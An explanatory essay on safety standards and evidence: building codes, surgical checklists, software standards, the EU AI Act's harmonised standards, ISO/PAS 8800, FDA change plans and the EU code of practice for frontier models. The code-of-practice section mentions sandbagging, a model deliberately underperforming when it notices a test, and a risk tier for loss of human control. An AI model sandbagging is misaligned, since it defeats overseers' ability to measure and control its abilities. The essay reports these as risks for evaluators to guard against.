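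These methods address bias better than they address Wassyng's objection. Reviewers still have to judge when an answer to a doubt is good enough, and for a frontier model the probabilities in the ratio are mostly guesses. Wassyng and other researchers later suggested that a committee could write a template for one type of product, such as an insulin pump, that sets the main claims, the kinds of evidence and the acceptance criteria in advance. Makers would then complete an argument that experts had already examined. This requires different makers' products of that type to be much the same.

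### Choosing between a list and an argument

A list of tests suits hazards that are well understood and recur in similar forms. It is easy to check, holds every maker to the same requirements, and applies the lessons of past accidents even when an engineer has never heard of them. An inspector shouldn't have to evaluate an argument for the safety of a standard lap joint. Some rules for AI training are already simple enough for a list. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI decided to train its frontier models without live internet access, and an auditor can check that more easily than a claim that the models would behave well online.

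An argument is more useful than a list of tests when a design is new, when its parts interact in ways that separate tests would miss, or when makers need freedom to try different solutions. The best use of a safety case may be to explain why a set of tests is enough and what would show that it isn't. A standard can still require every maker to run certain basic tests and ask for an argument about the remaining risks, so that makers can't use a persuasive argument to skip those tests.

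Experts disagree about how far arguments should turn into lists of tests over time. Clymer and colleagues suggest converting good arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety cases are supposed to change with the system and its setting, and that fixed rules would remove the flexibility that justifies using safety cases. Building codes are some evidence that conversion can work, because a committee may add a new material to its tables after years of good results. Conversion would be premature for frontier models, since each new version can behave differently and few arguments have a long record.

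A new design is a reason to ask for an argument only if someone is able to judge the argument and free to reject it. Otherwise, Westover prefers blunt limits, such as a ban on using AI models for AI research until six months after they were made. These limits would hold back some safe work and allow some dangerous work, but an inspector could enforce them without deciding whether a model is trustworthy.

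## Do such standards reduce harm?

Lists of tests and safety cases both cost money and take time, and are worthwhile only if they reduce harm. Whether they do is hard to check. Boiler explosions became rarer after ASME published its code, for example, but makers were also getting better steel, and nobody knows how many boilers would have burst without the code. A good study needs a comparison group, such as similar houses, patients or firms that the standard did not apply to. Studies of building codes provide the best evidence of this kind. Studies of surgery and factories are weaker, and research on safety-critical software has hardly begun.

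### Houses in hurricanes

Hurricane Andrew destroyed about 25,000 homes in Florida in 1992 and showed that building practice and code enforcement there had been getting worse for two decades. The state responded with a strict statewide code, which it fully enacted in 2001. Owners of older homes did not have to upgrade them, so houses built under the old and new rules now face the same storms.

Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018) compared the insured losses of the two groups over ten years in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*. Their data covered about one Florida home in eight, nearly 600,000 claims and 18 storms, according to *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions* (The Journalist's Resource). In *Building for Disaster* (The Regulatory Review), the researchers report that homes built under the code had 53 per cent less damage. Owners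 of these homes were also less likely to file a claim, which brings the full reduction to 72 per cent.

The researchers allowed for the speed and duration of the wind, but the effect of a house's age is harder to separate from the effect of the code. A house built in 2003 was almost new when the 2004 storms hit, while many older houses had worn roofs. Some of the 72 per cent could therefore come from newer roofs rather than from the code.

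Wolf and Takeuchi (2026) reduced this problem in *Are Building Codes an Effective Adaptation to Wind Risk?* by comparing houses built just before and just after the change. They identified damaged houses from blue roof tarpaulins in aerial and satellite images taken after Hurricane Irma in 2017, and from new roofing permits. In counties that had used the older Standard Building Code, 6.8 per cent of houses built from 1999 to 2001 had damage, against 4.0 per cent of those built from 2002 to 2005, a raw drop of 41 per cent. The comparison at the changeover, which also allows for location and for newer houses generally doing better, gives a smaller effect. PreventionWeb reports that homes built under the new code were about 22 per cent less likely to suffer damage.

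Wolf and Takeuchi could measure the size of the damage only in Lee County, where drones had photographed the roofs. The average damaged area per house, counting undamaged houses as zero, was 27 per cent smaller under the new code. Other versions of the calculation gave reductions of 38 to 45 per cent. The method misses damage that needed neither a tarpaulin nor a roofing permit, and the study covers only one hurricane.

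These results suggest that the code is less effective than the 72 per cent figure implies, but it probably still saves more than it costs. Simmons and colleagues estimated that it saves $6 for every extra dollar of building cost. If the true reduction in losses were 27 per cent instead of 72, and nothing else in their calculation changed, the saving would still be a little over $2. Their earlier working paper put the saving at $2.37 over fifty years.

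Not all later revisions helped as much. The edition that took effect in 2005 reduced the share of damaged houses by about 1.6 percentage points in the same counties. The editions that took effect in 2009 and 2012 made no clear difference on average. By then a storm like Irma damaged only about 2 per cent of new houses, so there was little damage left to prevent.

### Houses in wildfires

A study of California's wildfire codes more convincingly separates the effect of the code from the effect of the house's age. After a fire in Oakland killed 25 people in 1991, the state began to require fire-resistant roofs in many high-risk areas. In 2008 it added rules for walls, windows, vents and decks. *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2021) uses records for almost all US homes exposed to wildfires between 2000 and 2020, including those that survived. It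 compares houses of different ages on the same street in the same fire.

A house built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points, or 40 per cent, less likely to burn down than one built in 1990. The improvement appeared immediately after each change in the rules. Newer houses had no similar advantage in parts of California without the rules, or in other states that relied on information and incentives to persuade owners, so age alone does not explain the result. A home was also about 2.5 percentage points less likely to burn down when a house less than 10 metres away met the code. These figures come from a 2021 draft, and the journal version by Baylis and Boomhower (2026) reaches the same conclusions about the survival of houses and the effect on neighbouring homes.

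The effect may be large partly because the code requires evidence from a test that closely resembles the real hazard. To earn the top rating, a roof covering must withstand a foot-square piece of burning wood for 90 minutes in a strong wind without catching fire. In a wildfire, burning debris lands on roofs in much the same way.

Not every study of building codes is favourable. Baylis and Boomhower note that the two earlier studies of hurricane codes conflict. The Florida study by Simmons and colleagues used totals for whole zip codes and so could not compare neighbours, while the other study covered only several hundred homes hit by Hurricane Charley in 2004. The Cato Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, cites research suggesting that codes led builders to focus on the government's requirements and neglect the weather. The wildfire results are more persuasive because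 they compare neighbours and include places without the rules, but they do not show that every code works.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) published a surgical safety checklist in 2008, which is a process rule. The surgical team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has received antibiotics.

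Alex Haynes and colleagues tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world and reported in 2009 that deaths fell by nearly half. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and David Urbach and colleagues compared deaths before and after 101 of them adopted one. In 2014 they reported a much smaller change, which was not statistically significant.

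| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 that took part in a trial programme | 101 under a provincial requirement |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,360 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Change in the risk of death | Fall of 47% | Fall of 8.5% |
| Range the data allow | Fall of 18% to 65% | Fall of 17% to rise of 1% |

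The last row gives a rough 95 per cent range, calculated from the other figures. The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. The small study is compatible with a true fall as small as 18 per cent, and the large one with a fall as large as 17 per cent, so a modest benefit is almost compatible with both. Neither study compared its hospitals with others that did not adopt the checklist, so other changes at the same time could have affected the results.

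The difference could also be real. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, thought the most likely explanation was that many teams had not actually used the checklist. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing, and the hospital will report full compliance. The eight hospitals in the first study had chosen to take part, and researchers helped them introduce the checklist and watched how they used it. Ontario's hospitals had to report a compliance figure, and they could do that without changing much in the operating theatre.

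Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. Their death rate before the checklist was already lower than the first eight hospitals' rate with it, although the two groups treated different patients. The Ontario study covered only three months before and three months after each hospital adopted the checklist, which may be too short a time for surgical teams to form new habits.

Other results are just as mixed. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links a heart-surgery checklist with 62 per cent fewer deaths. It also cites an Australian study in which deaths fell by 23 per cent, and an Italian one in which deaths within 90 days of surgery fell but deaths within 30 days did not. Comparing patients by how fully staff used a checklist can exaggerate its benefit, because teams are more likely to skip it in emergencies, when patients are already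 more likely to die.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies of the WHO checklist. In one American study of about 6,900 patients, wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent, but deaths hardly changed. Infections after heart surgery rose from 7.4 to 13.9 per cent, which could be chance. The fall after bowel surgery may also be partly chance, since a study that measures many outcomes will usually find that some improved.

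### When compulsion works

Compulsion seems to have worked for wildfire codes but achieved little for the checklist, most likely because it is easier to force people to install something than to do something well. An inspector can check whether a finished roof has the required covering, and that covering will protect the house even if the builder thought the rule was pointless. A checklist works only if the team uses it carefully, and no one can tell from a completed form whether they did.

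The gap between voluntary and compulsory use also depends on who volunteers. Hospitals that join a trial are probably more interested in safety than average, so their results overstate how well the same procedure will work elsewhere. A committee that makes a voluntary practice compulsory should expect a smaller benefit than the early adopters had.

Enforcement also matters for buildings. *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2017) found that proper local administration and enforcement of Florida's code reduced windstorm losses by a further 15 to 25 per cent. The study measured enforcement using existing ratings of local building departments. Towns with good departments may also have richer residents or better builders, so some of that reduction may not be due to enforcement.

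David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson found stronger evidence by studying workplace inspections that California's safety agency had chosen at random. Inspected firms afterwards had fewer injuries than similar firms that the agency had not picked, and because the selection was random, differences between the firms are unlikely to explain the result. Capital & Main reports that the lower injury numbers and costs lasted at least four years. Both groups were subject to the same rules, so the study measured the effect of inspection alone. A trial of independent auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it also matters whom the inspector works for.

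### Quality-management certificates

ISO 9001 is a process standard for managing quality. A certified firm writes down its procedures, keeps records and corrects faults, and an outside auditor checks that it does. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched Californian firms that adopted the standard with similar firms that had not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 firms.

The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster. The effect on safety was small. In the 2008 version of the study, Levine and Toffel report that injury rates fell slightly among adopters but total injury costs did not. One possible reason is that the firms prevented minor injuries, while a few serious ones account for most of the cost. Matching can't rule out that better-run firms are both safer and more likely to seek a certificate.

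*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* studied 92 countries between 1993 and 2012. A 1 per cent rise in the number of ISO 9001 certificates was associated with 0.04 per cent fewer injuries, so even a doubling would correspond to a fall of less than 3 per cent. This is only a correlation, and countries that gain certificates often get richer and improve their labour laws at the same time.

Weak results are not surprising, because the auditor checks how a firm controls the quality of its products. A factory could make excellent saws with a machine that injures its workers and still deserve its certificate. The studies are therefore a poor test of process rules written for safety, but they do suggest that a certificate for good management is weak evidence about a particular danger the auditor did not examine.

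### Standards for safety-critical software

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway conclude that little is known about whether standards such as DO-178C, which airliner makers follow, work. Their paper grew out of a 2014 workshop on how to test such standards. Airliners have an excellent safety record, but the researchers find this unconvincing as evidence for the standards, because careful companies might build safe software and also comply with the standard without the standard having caused the safety. Some people at the workshop thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

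Accident counts are unlikely to show whether such standards reduce harm. Suppose aircraft flew the same number of hours under two software standards, and one standard halved the rate of accidents caused by software. Researchers would need roughly 46 accidents under the worse standard and 23 under the better one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and such accidents are far too rare for that. Companies are also reluctant to release their records of faults, which competitors or lawyers could use against them.

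People also disagree about what it means for a standard to work. It might reduce uncertainty about whether a system is safe, prevent particular mistakes, keep incompetent firms out of the market, or give a certifier the power to refuse approval. A standard with mediocre technical requirements could still do the last of these well. Many software standards also aim mainly to show that a program meets its requirements, which was not enough to make the Boeing 737 MAX safe.

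Graydon and Holloway describe several studies that would be more practical than counting accidents:

- Plant faults in a program and count how many of them reviewers find with a technique that the standard requires.
- Ask assessors how they interpret the same objective. If they disagree, the standard cannot be giving consistent results.
- Check whether software built to a higher integrity level actually has fewer dangerous faults.
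- When a new edition adds a rule against a known problem, such as programs that respond too late, count whether the problem becomes rarer.

Each of these studies tests only part of a standard. Reviewers might find most of the planted faults and still miss the kinds that nobody thought to plant. Professional engineers are also hard to recruit for experiments, and students may not behave like them. But a bad result would be informative. If software at the higher integrity levels had as many dangerous faults as software at the lower levels, makers would be paying for a great deal of evidence with no visible benefit.

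### Measuring the effect of an AI standard

None of these studies involved a standard for AI, but some of their methods would transfer. Planting faults should be easier in AI models than in aircraft software, because researchers can train a model to misbehave in a known way and give identical copies to several assessors. If assessors following the same standard reach different verdicts, the standard is not precise enough, and researchers can learn this without waiting for an accident.

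Measuring actual harm would be harder. The Florida and California studies worked because they could compare old and new houses in the same storm or on the same street. AI developers often withdraw an old model when they release its successor, and the two usually differ in ability and number of users as well as in the rules they had to meet. Researchers would need products with similar abilities and uses, only some of which the standard covered. They would also need a way of recording harm that the standard did not change. If the standard required developers to report incidents, recorded incidents could rise in the first year even if fewer people were being harmed.

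## What evidence do standards for AI products ask for?

Nobody can yet measure whether standards for AI products reduce harm, because most of them are new or unfinished. The largest set supports the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law whose duties for *high-risk* systems apply from December 2027. These standards require extensive evidence about how companies work and what they have tested, but rarely specify how good the results must be.

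### From a law to a standard

The EU AI Act's high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, along with AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. For these systems, Articles 9 to 15 set duties on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The duties are broad. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure.

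*Harmonised standards* are supposed to supply the detail. They come about in five steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies.
2. Their joint committee on AI drafts each standard, and the national bodies comment and vote.
3. The Commission reviews the substance of the finished text to see whether it reflects the law, according to the European Commission's own guide to the process.
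4. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
5. Anyone who follows the standard then benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities treat the system as meeting the legal duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

The request that the European Commission sent to the two associations says the presumption applies to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". Following a standard that covers only logging therefore creates no presumption that a product meets the accuracy requirements. An older European Union decision on product rules says that a member state or the Commission should be able to object to a harmonised standard that does not entirely satisfy the law.

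This gives a private committee a lot of influence over what the law means in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained about this, according to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In November 2026, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed.

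Slow progress on the standards was one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. A private employer's hiring software could therefore stay in use for years without any of the evidence described here.

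### Complying without a harmonised standard

The company responsible for a system, which the Act calls its *provider*, can comply without using the harmonised standards. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which includes the October 2025 draft of a standard on quality management, lists four options that providers can combine: harmonised standards, detailed rules that the Commission adopts itself (*common specifications*), other standards, and their own technical solutions. As an example of the last option, the draft describes a maker of AI fall detectors that develops its approach from an in-depth risk assessment.

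A provider that does not follow a standard must describe in detail, in its technical documentation, how it met each requirement. If common specifications exist and the provider departs from them, it must justify that its solution is at least equivalent. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems whether or not they follow a standard, so no official has to approve that solution.

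Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception. A provider that fully applies harmonised standards may assess its own system, while one that does not must use a *notified body*, an outside assessor designated by a government. Following the standard can therefore replace independent assessment, which is lenient if the standard lets the provider set the pass mark. Medical devices and most other regulated products follow the assessment procedures of their own sectors.

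### EN 18286 and the provider's records

The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

EN 18286 has a much narrower legal effect than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it claims that the standard "changes everything". According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Providers still need separate evidence for Articles 9 to 15, which include requirements on accuracy, security and training data.

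The draft defines quality as meeting the legal requirements, and notes that ISO 9001 also includes customers' expectations. The provider must write down a strategy for complying with the law. Other clauses cover design, testing, data, suppliers, changes, monitoring after release, serious incidents and failures to meet requirements. For hiring software, the documentation might include the test results for each version, a note that the supplier of the underlying model had updated it, and a record of how staff handled a rejected applicant's complaint. Under the Act, the provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

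CEN also distinguishes *verification* from *validation*. Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation confirms that those requirements are adequate for the system's purpose. Suppose hiring software must agree with a panel of recruiters on 90 per cent of applicants. Tests can verify that it does, but validation would have to show that the panel's opinions are a good guide to who can do the job, which is harder and probably matters more.

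For risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy or freedom from discrimination, the draft accepts kinds of evidence that engineers rarely use and that don't produce a number to compare with a limit. A provider can consult people the system may affect, ask independent experts to review it, or talk to the public bodies that protect those rights.

Complete records under EN 18286, like those under ISO 9001, are weak evidence about any particular danger. EN 18286 leaves most of the work on dangers to a separate standard.

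### The draft on risk management

That separate standard is still a draft, prEN 18228, which national bodies received for comment in May 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The draft treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A provider identifies what could go wrong in the intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, including deliberate misuse. The provider estimates each risk, compares it with criteria the provider has set, reduces it where necessary, and evaluates what remains, the *residual risk*.

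Suppose the hiring software wrongly rejects qualified applicants who have taken a career break. The provider decides in advance that their rejection rate may be at most 2 percentage points higher than that of other qualified applicants, but testing shows a gap of 6 points. The Act expects the provider to try to fix the design first, then add safeguards such as human review, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. After retraining, the gap falls to 1.5 points, so the residual risk is within the provider's limit.

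A separate clause covers the *overall* residual risk, because many small risks can add up. Suppose the software had ten unrelated faults, each of which wrongly rejected 1 per cent of qualified applicants. Each fault might pass by itself, but together they would reject nearly 10 per cent of those applicants.

The draft's clause on testing covers the test plan, tests in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. The provider must write the plan down and keep it in its risk management file. Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. This should stop a provider from seeing its results and then choosing a pass mark just below them. But a provider that has already tried out the software informally will have a good idea of what it can pass.

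*Objective evidence* is defined very broadly as data that support the existence or truth of something, whether from observation, measurement, testing or other means. One annex covers objective evidence for the acceptability criteria themselves. It takes up about one page of a draft of about 70 pages and is informative, meaning that it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

The eight parts of an evidence requirement show how much the draft leaves to the provider:

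| Part | How it is settled for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Claim | The remaining risk is acceptable for the purpose the provider has stated |
| Kind of evidence | Observation, measurement, testing or other means |
| Method | The provider's test plan |
| Amount | The provider's test plan |
| Acceptance criterion | The provider's own criteria, set through a process in the draft |
| Producer | The provider |
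| Judge | Usually the provider, under the Act |
| Lapse | No fixed date, but regular review throughout the system's life |

The provider must take account of the *state of the art*, so it is not completely free. The draft defines this as generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. If most hiring software performs badly, a provider could argue that a poor result is normal. The Act also lets market authorities investigate and reject a system, but they would have to decide for themselves what level of risk was too high.

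### Accuracy, robustness and data

CEN and CENELEC are writing several companion standards. The first part of their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers logging, and a second part will cover accuracy and robustness. Their draft *prEN 18282* (2026) covers cybersecurity, and prEN 18284 covers data quality and governance.

These drafts have to turn some vague legal wording into tests. The Act requires providers to state the level of accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use, but a stated figure is useful only if the metric is a good one. Suppose hiring software is right about 97 per cent of applicants educated in the country and 77 per cent of those educated abroad, who make up a tenth of applicants. The provider could truthfully report an overall accuracy of 95 per cent, even though the software is wrong about nearly a quarter of the applicants educated abroad.

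Robustness means that a system keeps working despite errors, faults or unexpected inputs. A provider might test the hiring software with spelling mistakes or an unusual page layout and count how often its verdict changes. Someone has to decide which variations to test and how many changed verdicts to allow.

The Act requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. A data standard can require a provider to record where its data came from, look for gaps and explain how it dealt with them. Stating in general how many foreign-educated applicants a data set needs is much harder, because the number depends on how much they differ from one another, how rare the job is and how small an error the provider needs to detect.

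An existing international standard on data quality for machine learning takes the same approach. 24 Chasa's *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian news report, says that the EU has adopted this Chinese-led standard. Chinese officials announced the adoption in November 2026 and said the standard would be an important basis for assessing conformity with European requirements. As the standard's title indicates, it is a framework of processes. It can help a provider organise its checks, but a provider could follow it and still end up with unrepresentative data.

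### Certifying an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI, and companies often advertise their certificates for it. It covers the organisation as a whole. The company sets a policy, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and chooses controls to deal with them. An annex lists 38 possible controls, and the company must justify any it leaves out. An outside auditor then checks that the management system works as described. Certificates usually last three years, with shorter audits in between.

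A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has shown that it manages AI in an orderly way within the scope it chose for the certificate, but not that any particular product passed a test. The company's own objectives also influence what it counts as a risk, whereas CEN-CENELEC states that prEN 18228 is not meant for managing risks to organisations. An annex to EN 18286 matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company should be able to reuse much of its paperwork. However, the certificate does not give the company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

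### From a hazard to a test in a car

Standards for a single industry can be more specific. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. It builds on two older standards, ISO 26262 for dangers that arise when something breaks and ISO 21448 for dangers that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough. (The EU regulates cars mainly through its vehicle-approval laws, so most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to them directly.)

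Some cars brake automatically when their camera detects an obstacle. If the neural network in such a car mistakes the shadow of a bridge for a lorry, the car may stop suddenly on a motorway and be hit from behind. An engineer could derive a test from this hazard in four steps, illustrated here with invented figures.

1. The maker decides how often it will accept the hazard, say one needless emergency stop per million kilometres.
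2. It divides the task between components. A radar check blocks nine out of ten false obstacles, so the network may report one false obstacle per 100,000 kilometres.
3. It specifies what the data must contain, such as bridges, low sun and wet roads, and keeps the test recordings separate from the training data.
4. It plays recordings of real driving through the network. By the zero-failure rule, 300,000 kilometres without a false obstacle would support the limit with 95 per cent confidence.

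The radar figure needs evidence too, because a metal bridge can produce a strong radar echo as well as a shadow, so the two components may fail together. If they do, the network's limit is too lenient. A reviewer should find this problem in the safety argument that ISO/PAS 8800 requires. The standard also expects the maker to keep monitoring the system once customers are driving the car.

This chain is much more concrete than anything in the drafts for the AI Act, but it starts from a figure the maker chose. Another maker could choose one needless stop per 100,000 kilometres and follow each step just as carefully.

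The US rule on automatic emergency braking, issued in 2024, instead sets the same limit for every maker. It includes two tests for false alarms, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, in either test. Anyone can repeat the tests, but they provide no evidence about false alarms caused by shadows under bridges.

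### Agreeing the evidence before a change

Makers of medical software want to retrain their models after approval, but the FDA normally needs to review a significant change before its release. In 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

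Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts: a description of the changes the maker intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The testing part includes the acceptance criteria, which the FDA sees before the new version exists.

For example, the plan for software that detects bleeding in brain scans might allow retraining for a new type of scanner if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of bleeds the retrained version finds lies wholly above 90 per cent. If the retrained version finds 94 per cent of bleeds in a test on 400 scans that show bleeding, the interval starts at about 91 per cent and the version passes. If it finds the same share in a test on only 100 such scans, the interval starts at about 87 per cent and the version fails. A good plan would also limit false alarms, since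 software that flagged every scan would find every bleed.

If the new version fails, the maker cannot release it under the plan. A change outside the plan, such as using the software to look for tumours, would normally need a new application. The plan therefore covers the pass mark, the amount of evidence and when the old approval stops applying, which the other documents mostly leave open. The maker proposes the figures, but the FDA must agree to them.

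Under the EU AI Act, a change after release counts as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment, only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment. If the provider assesses the system itself, no outsider has to approve the planned changes or the tests for them.

### Who should set the pass mark?

Apart from the FDA's plans and the American braking tests, these documents mostly specify a process and let the maker set the threshold. This is reasonable because uses differ too much for one figure. Missing 5 per cent of brain bleeds does a very different kind of harm from missing 5 per cent of suitable applicants. Even within one use, an error rate that is tolerable when a person reviews every decision may be far too high when nobody does. A single threshold for all high-risk AI would probably be impossible for some products to meet and useless for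 others.

Some harms are also hard to measure. CEN notes that its definition of severity does not imply a number, and lists considerations such as how many people are affected, whether they are children and whether the harm can be undone. A precise limit on interference with privacy might give a false impression of rigour.

The drawback, as with UL 4600, is that two products can meet the same standard and differ greatly in safety. Suppose one provider of hiring software allows its system to wrongly reject 2 per cent of qualified applicants and another allows 10 per cent. If 10,000 qualified people apply through each system, the first limit permits 200 wrongful rejections and the second permits 1,000. Both providers could write a test plan, meet their own criteria and keep excellent records. An authority could object to the 10 per cent limit, but if the Commission cites prEN 18228 in its present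 form, the second provider can reply that it complies with a harmonised standard.

A standard that leaves the figure open still requires a value judgement, because someone at the company selling the software has to decide how many qualified people may lose a chance at a job. Critics object that standards committees make public decisions in private, but a decision made inside one company is even more private.

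The two approaches could be combined, as they are for medical devices. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for these devices, also requires makers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels. Other standards, used alongside it, set limits for particular hazards. IEC 60601-1, for instance, generally allows no more than 10 microamperes of current to leak in normal use through a part designed for direct contact with the heart. A maker that meets such a limit does not have to set its own for that hazard.

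AI products have few standards of this kind. They would be most feasible for products with a narrow use and an agreed measure of success, such as finding bleeds in brain scans, where committees could look at how well existing products and doctors perform. Standards for hiring software would be harder to set, because employers rarely learn how well the people they rejected would have done the job.

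## What evidence must developers of frontier models produce?

The AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which other companies build into products such as hiring software. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, more than a year before the high-risk duties apply. The strictest duties concern *systemic risks*, large-scale harms that come from the abilities of the most advanced models. A developer has to test its model for these risks, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and send the explanation to a regulator. American state laws rely more on publication, but in both places the developer chooses which test result counts as a pass.

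### The EU's code of practice

Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code from July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for developers who sign.

The duties behind the code bind companies whether or not they sign. They cover any frontier developer that used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model it offers in the EU, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other adequate way, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code, and it may receive more requests for information. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon,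 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### Setting risk tiers in advance

Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large cyberattacks; manipulation of people on a large scale; and humans losing control of the model. For each risk, the developer defines *risk tiers*, which are levels of danger described mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and must always include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer also records the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models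 will reach the next one.

Suppose a developer measures hacking ability with 40 tasks and sets the next tier at 20 tasks solved. The code requires a safety margin because the tests may understate the model's ability, the model may improve later, and safeguards may fail. The developer therefore treats 16 solved tasks as reaching the tier. If a new model solves 14, the developer can release it with its present safeguards. If it solves 18, the developer must add the safeguards planned for that tier and assess the risk again before going further.

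Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. This commits them to stop otherwise, but the judgment depends on figures that the developer picked. The developer has to justify its tiers to the AI Office, though the code contains no figures to compare them with. Another company could use easier tasks or set the same tier at 30. A signatory can also express the estimated risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

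### Drawing out what a model can do

A weak test can put a dangerous model in a low tier, so the code sets requirements for *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. Testers' methods must be at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond best practice. The draft standard on risk management for AI products uses the same phrase less strictly, to mean generally accepted good practice.

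The code also requires testers to at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about, and to give the model the kinds of tools it will have in use. In the example, the model might solve 14 hacking tasks when testers only type in the instructions, and 18 when they let it run programs and try again after a failure. Criminals would do the same, so 18 is the relevant result. Testers must also reduce the risk of *sandbagging*, in which a model notices it is being tested and deliberately does badly.

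Testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses to write malicious software may still be able to. They test the safeguards separately, including under attack. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Results must be accurate within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. A large enough sample is one of several ways to show this, but the code doesn't specify a sample size or a confidence level.

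Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators who do not depend on them financially or operationally, though it is less clear whether an evaluator chosen by the developer can be truly independent. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint any. If it could not appoint any, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable in a young field, but it means that a shortage of evaluators reduces the evidence without necessarily delaying the release.

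After release, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, again unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

### The model report

Developers submit the evidence to the AI Office in a *model report*. It contains a detailed justification for accepting the risks, all relevant test results, a description of how testers elicited the model's abilities, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It must also cover the techniques the developer expects to use over the next six months and how future versions may differ.

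The developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can then look for problems that a score would not show, such as a software fault that stopped the model from finishing its tasks. But five samples can miss a less common fault. The chance that at least one of them shows the fault is 97 per cent if it affected half of the attempts, but only 41 per cent if it affected a tenth. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but if the first five show no fault, it may not know that it needs them.

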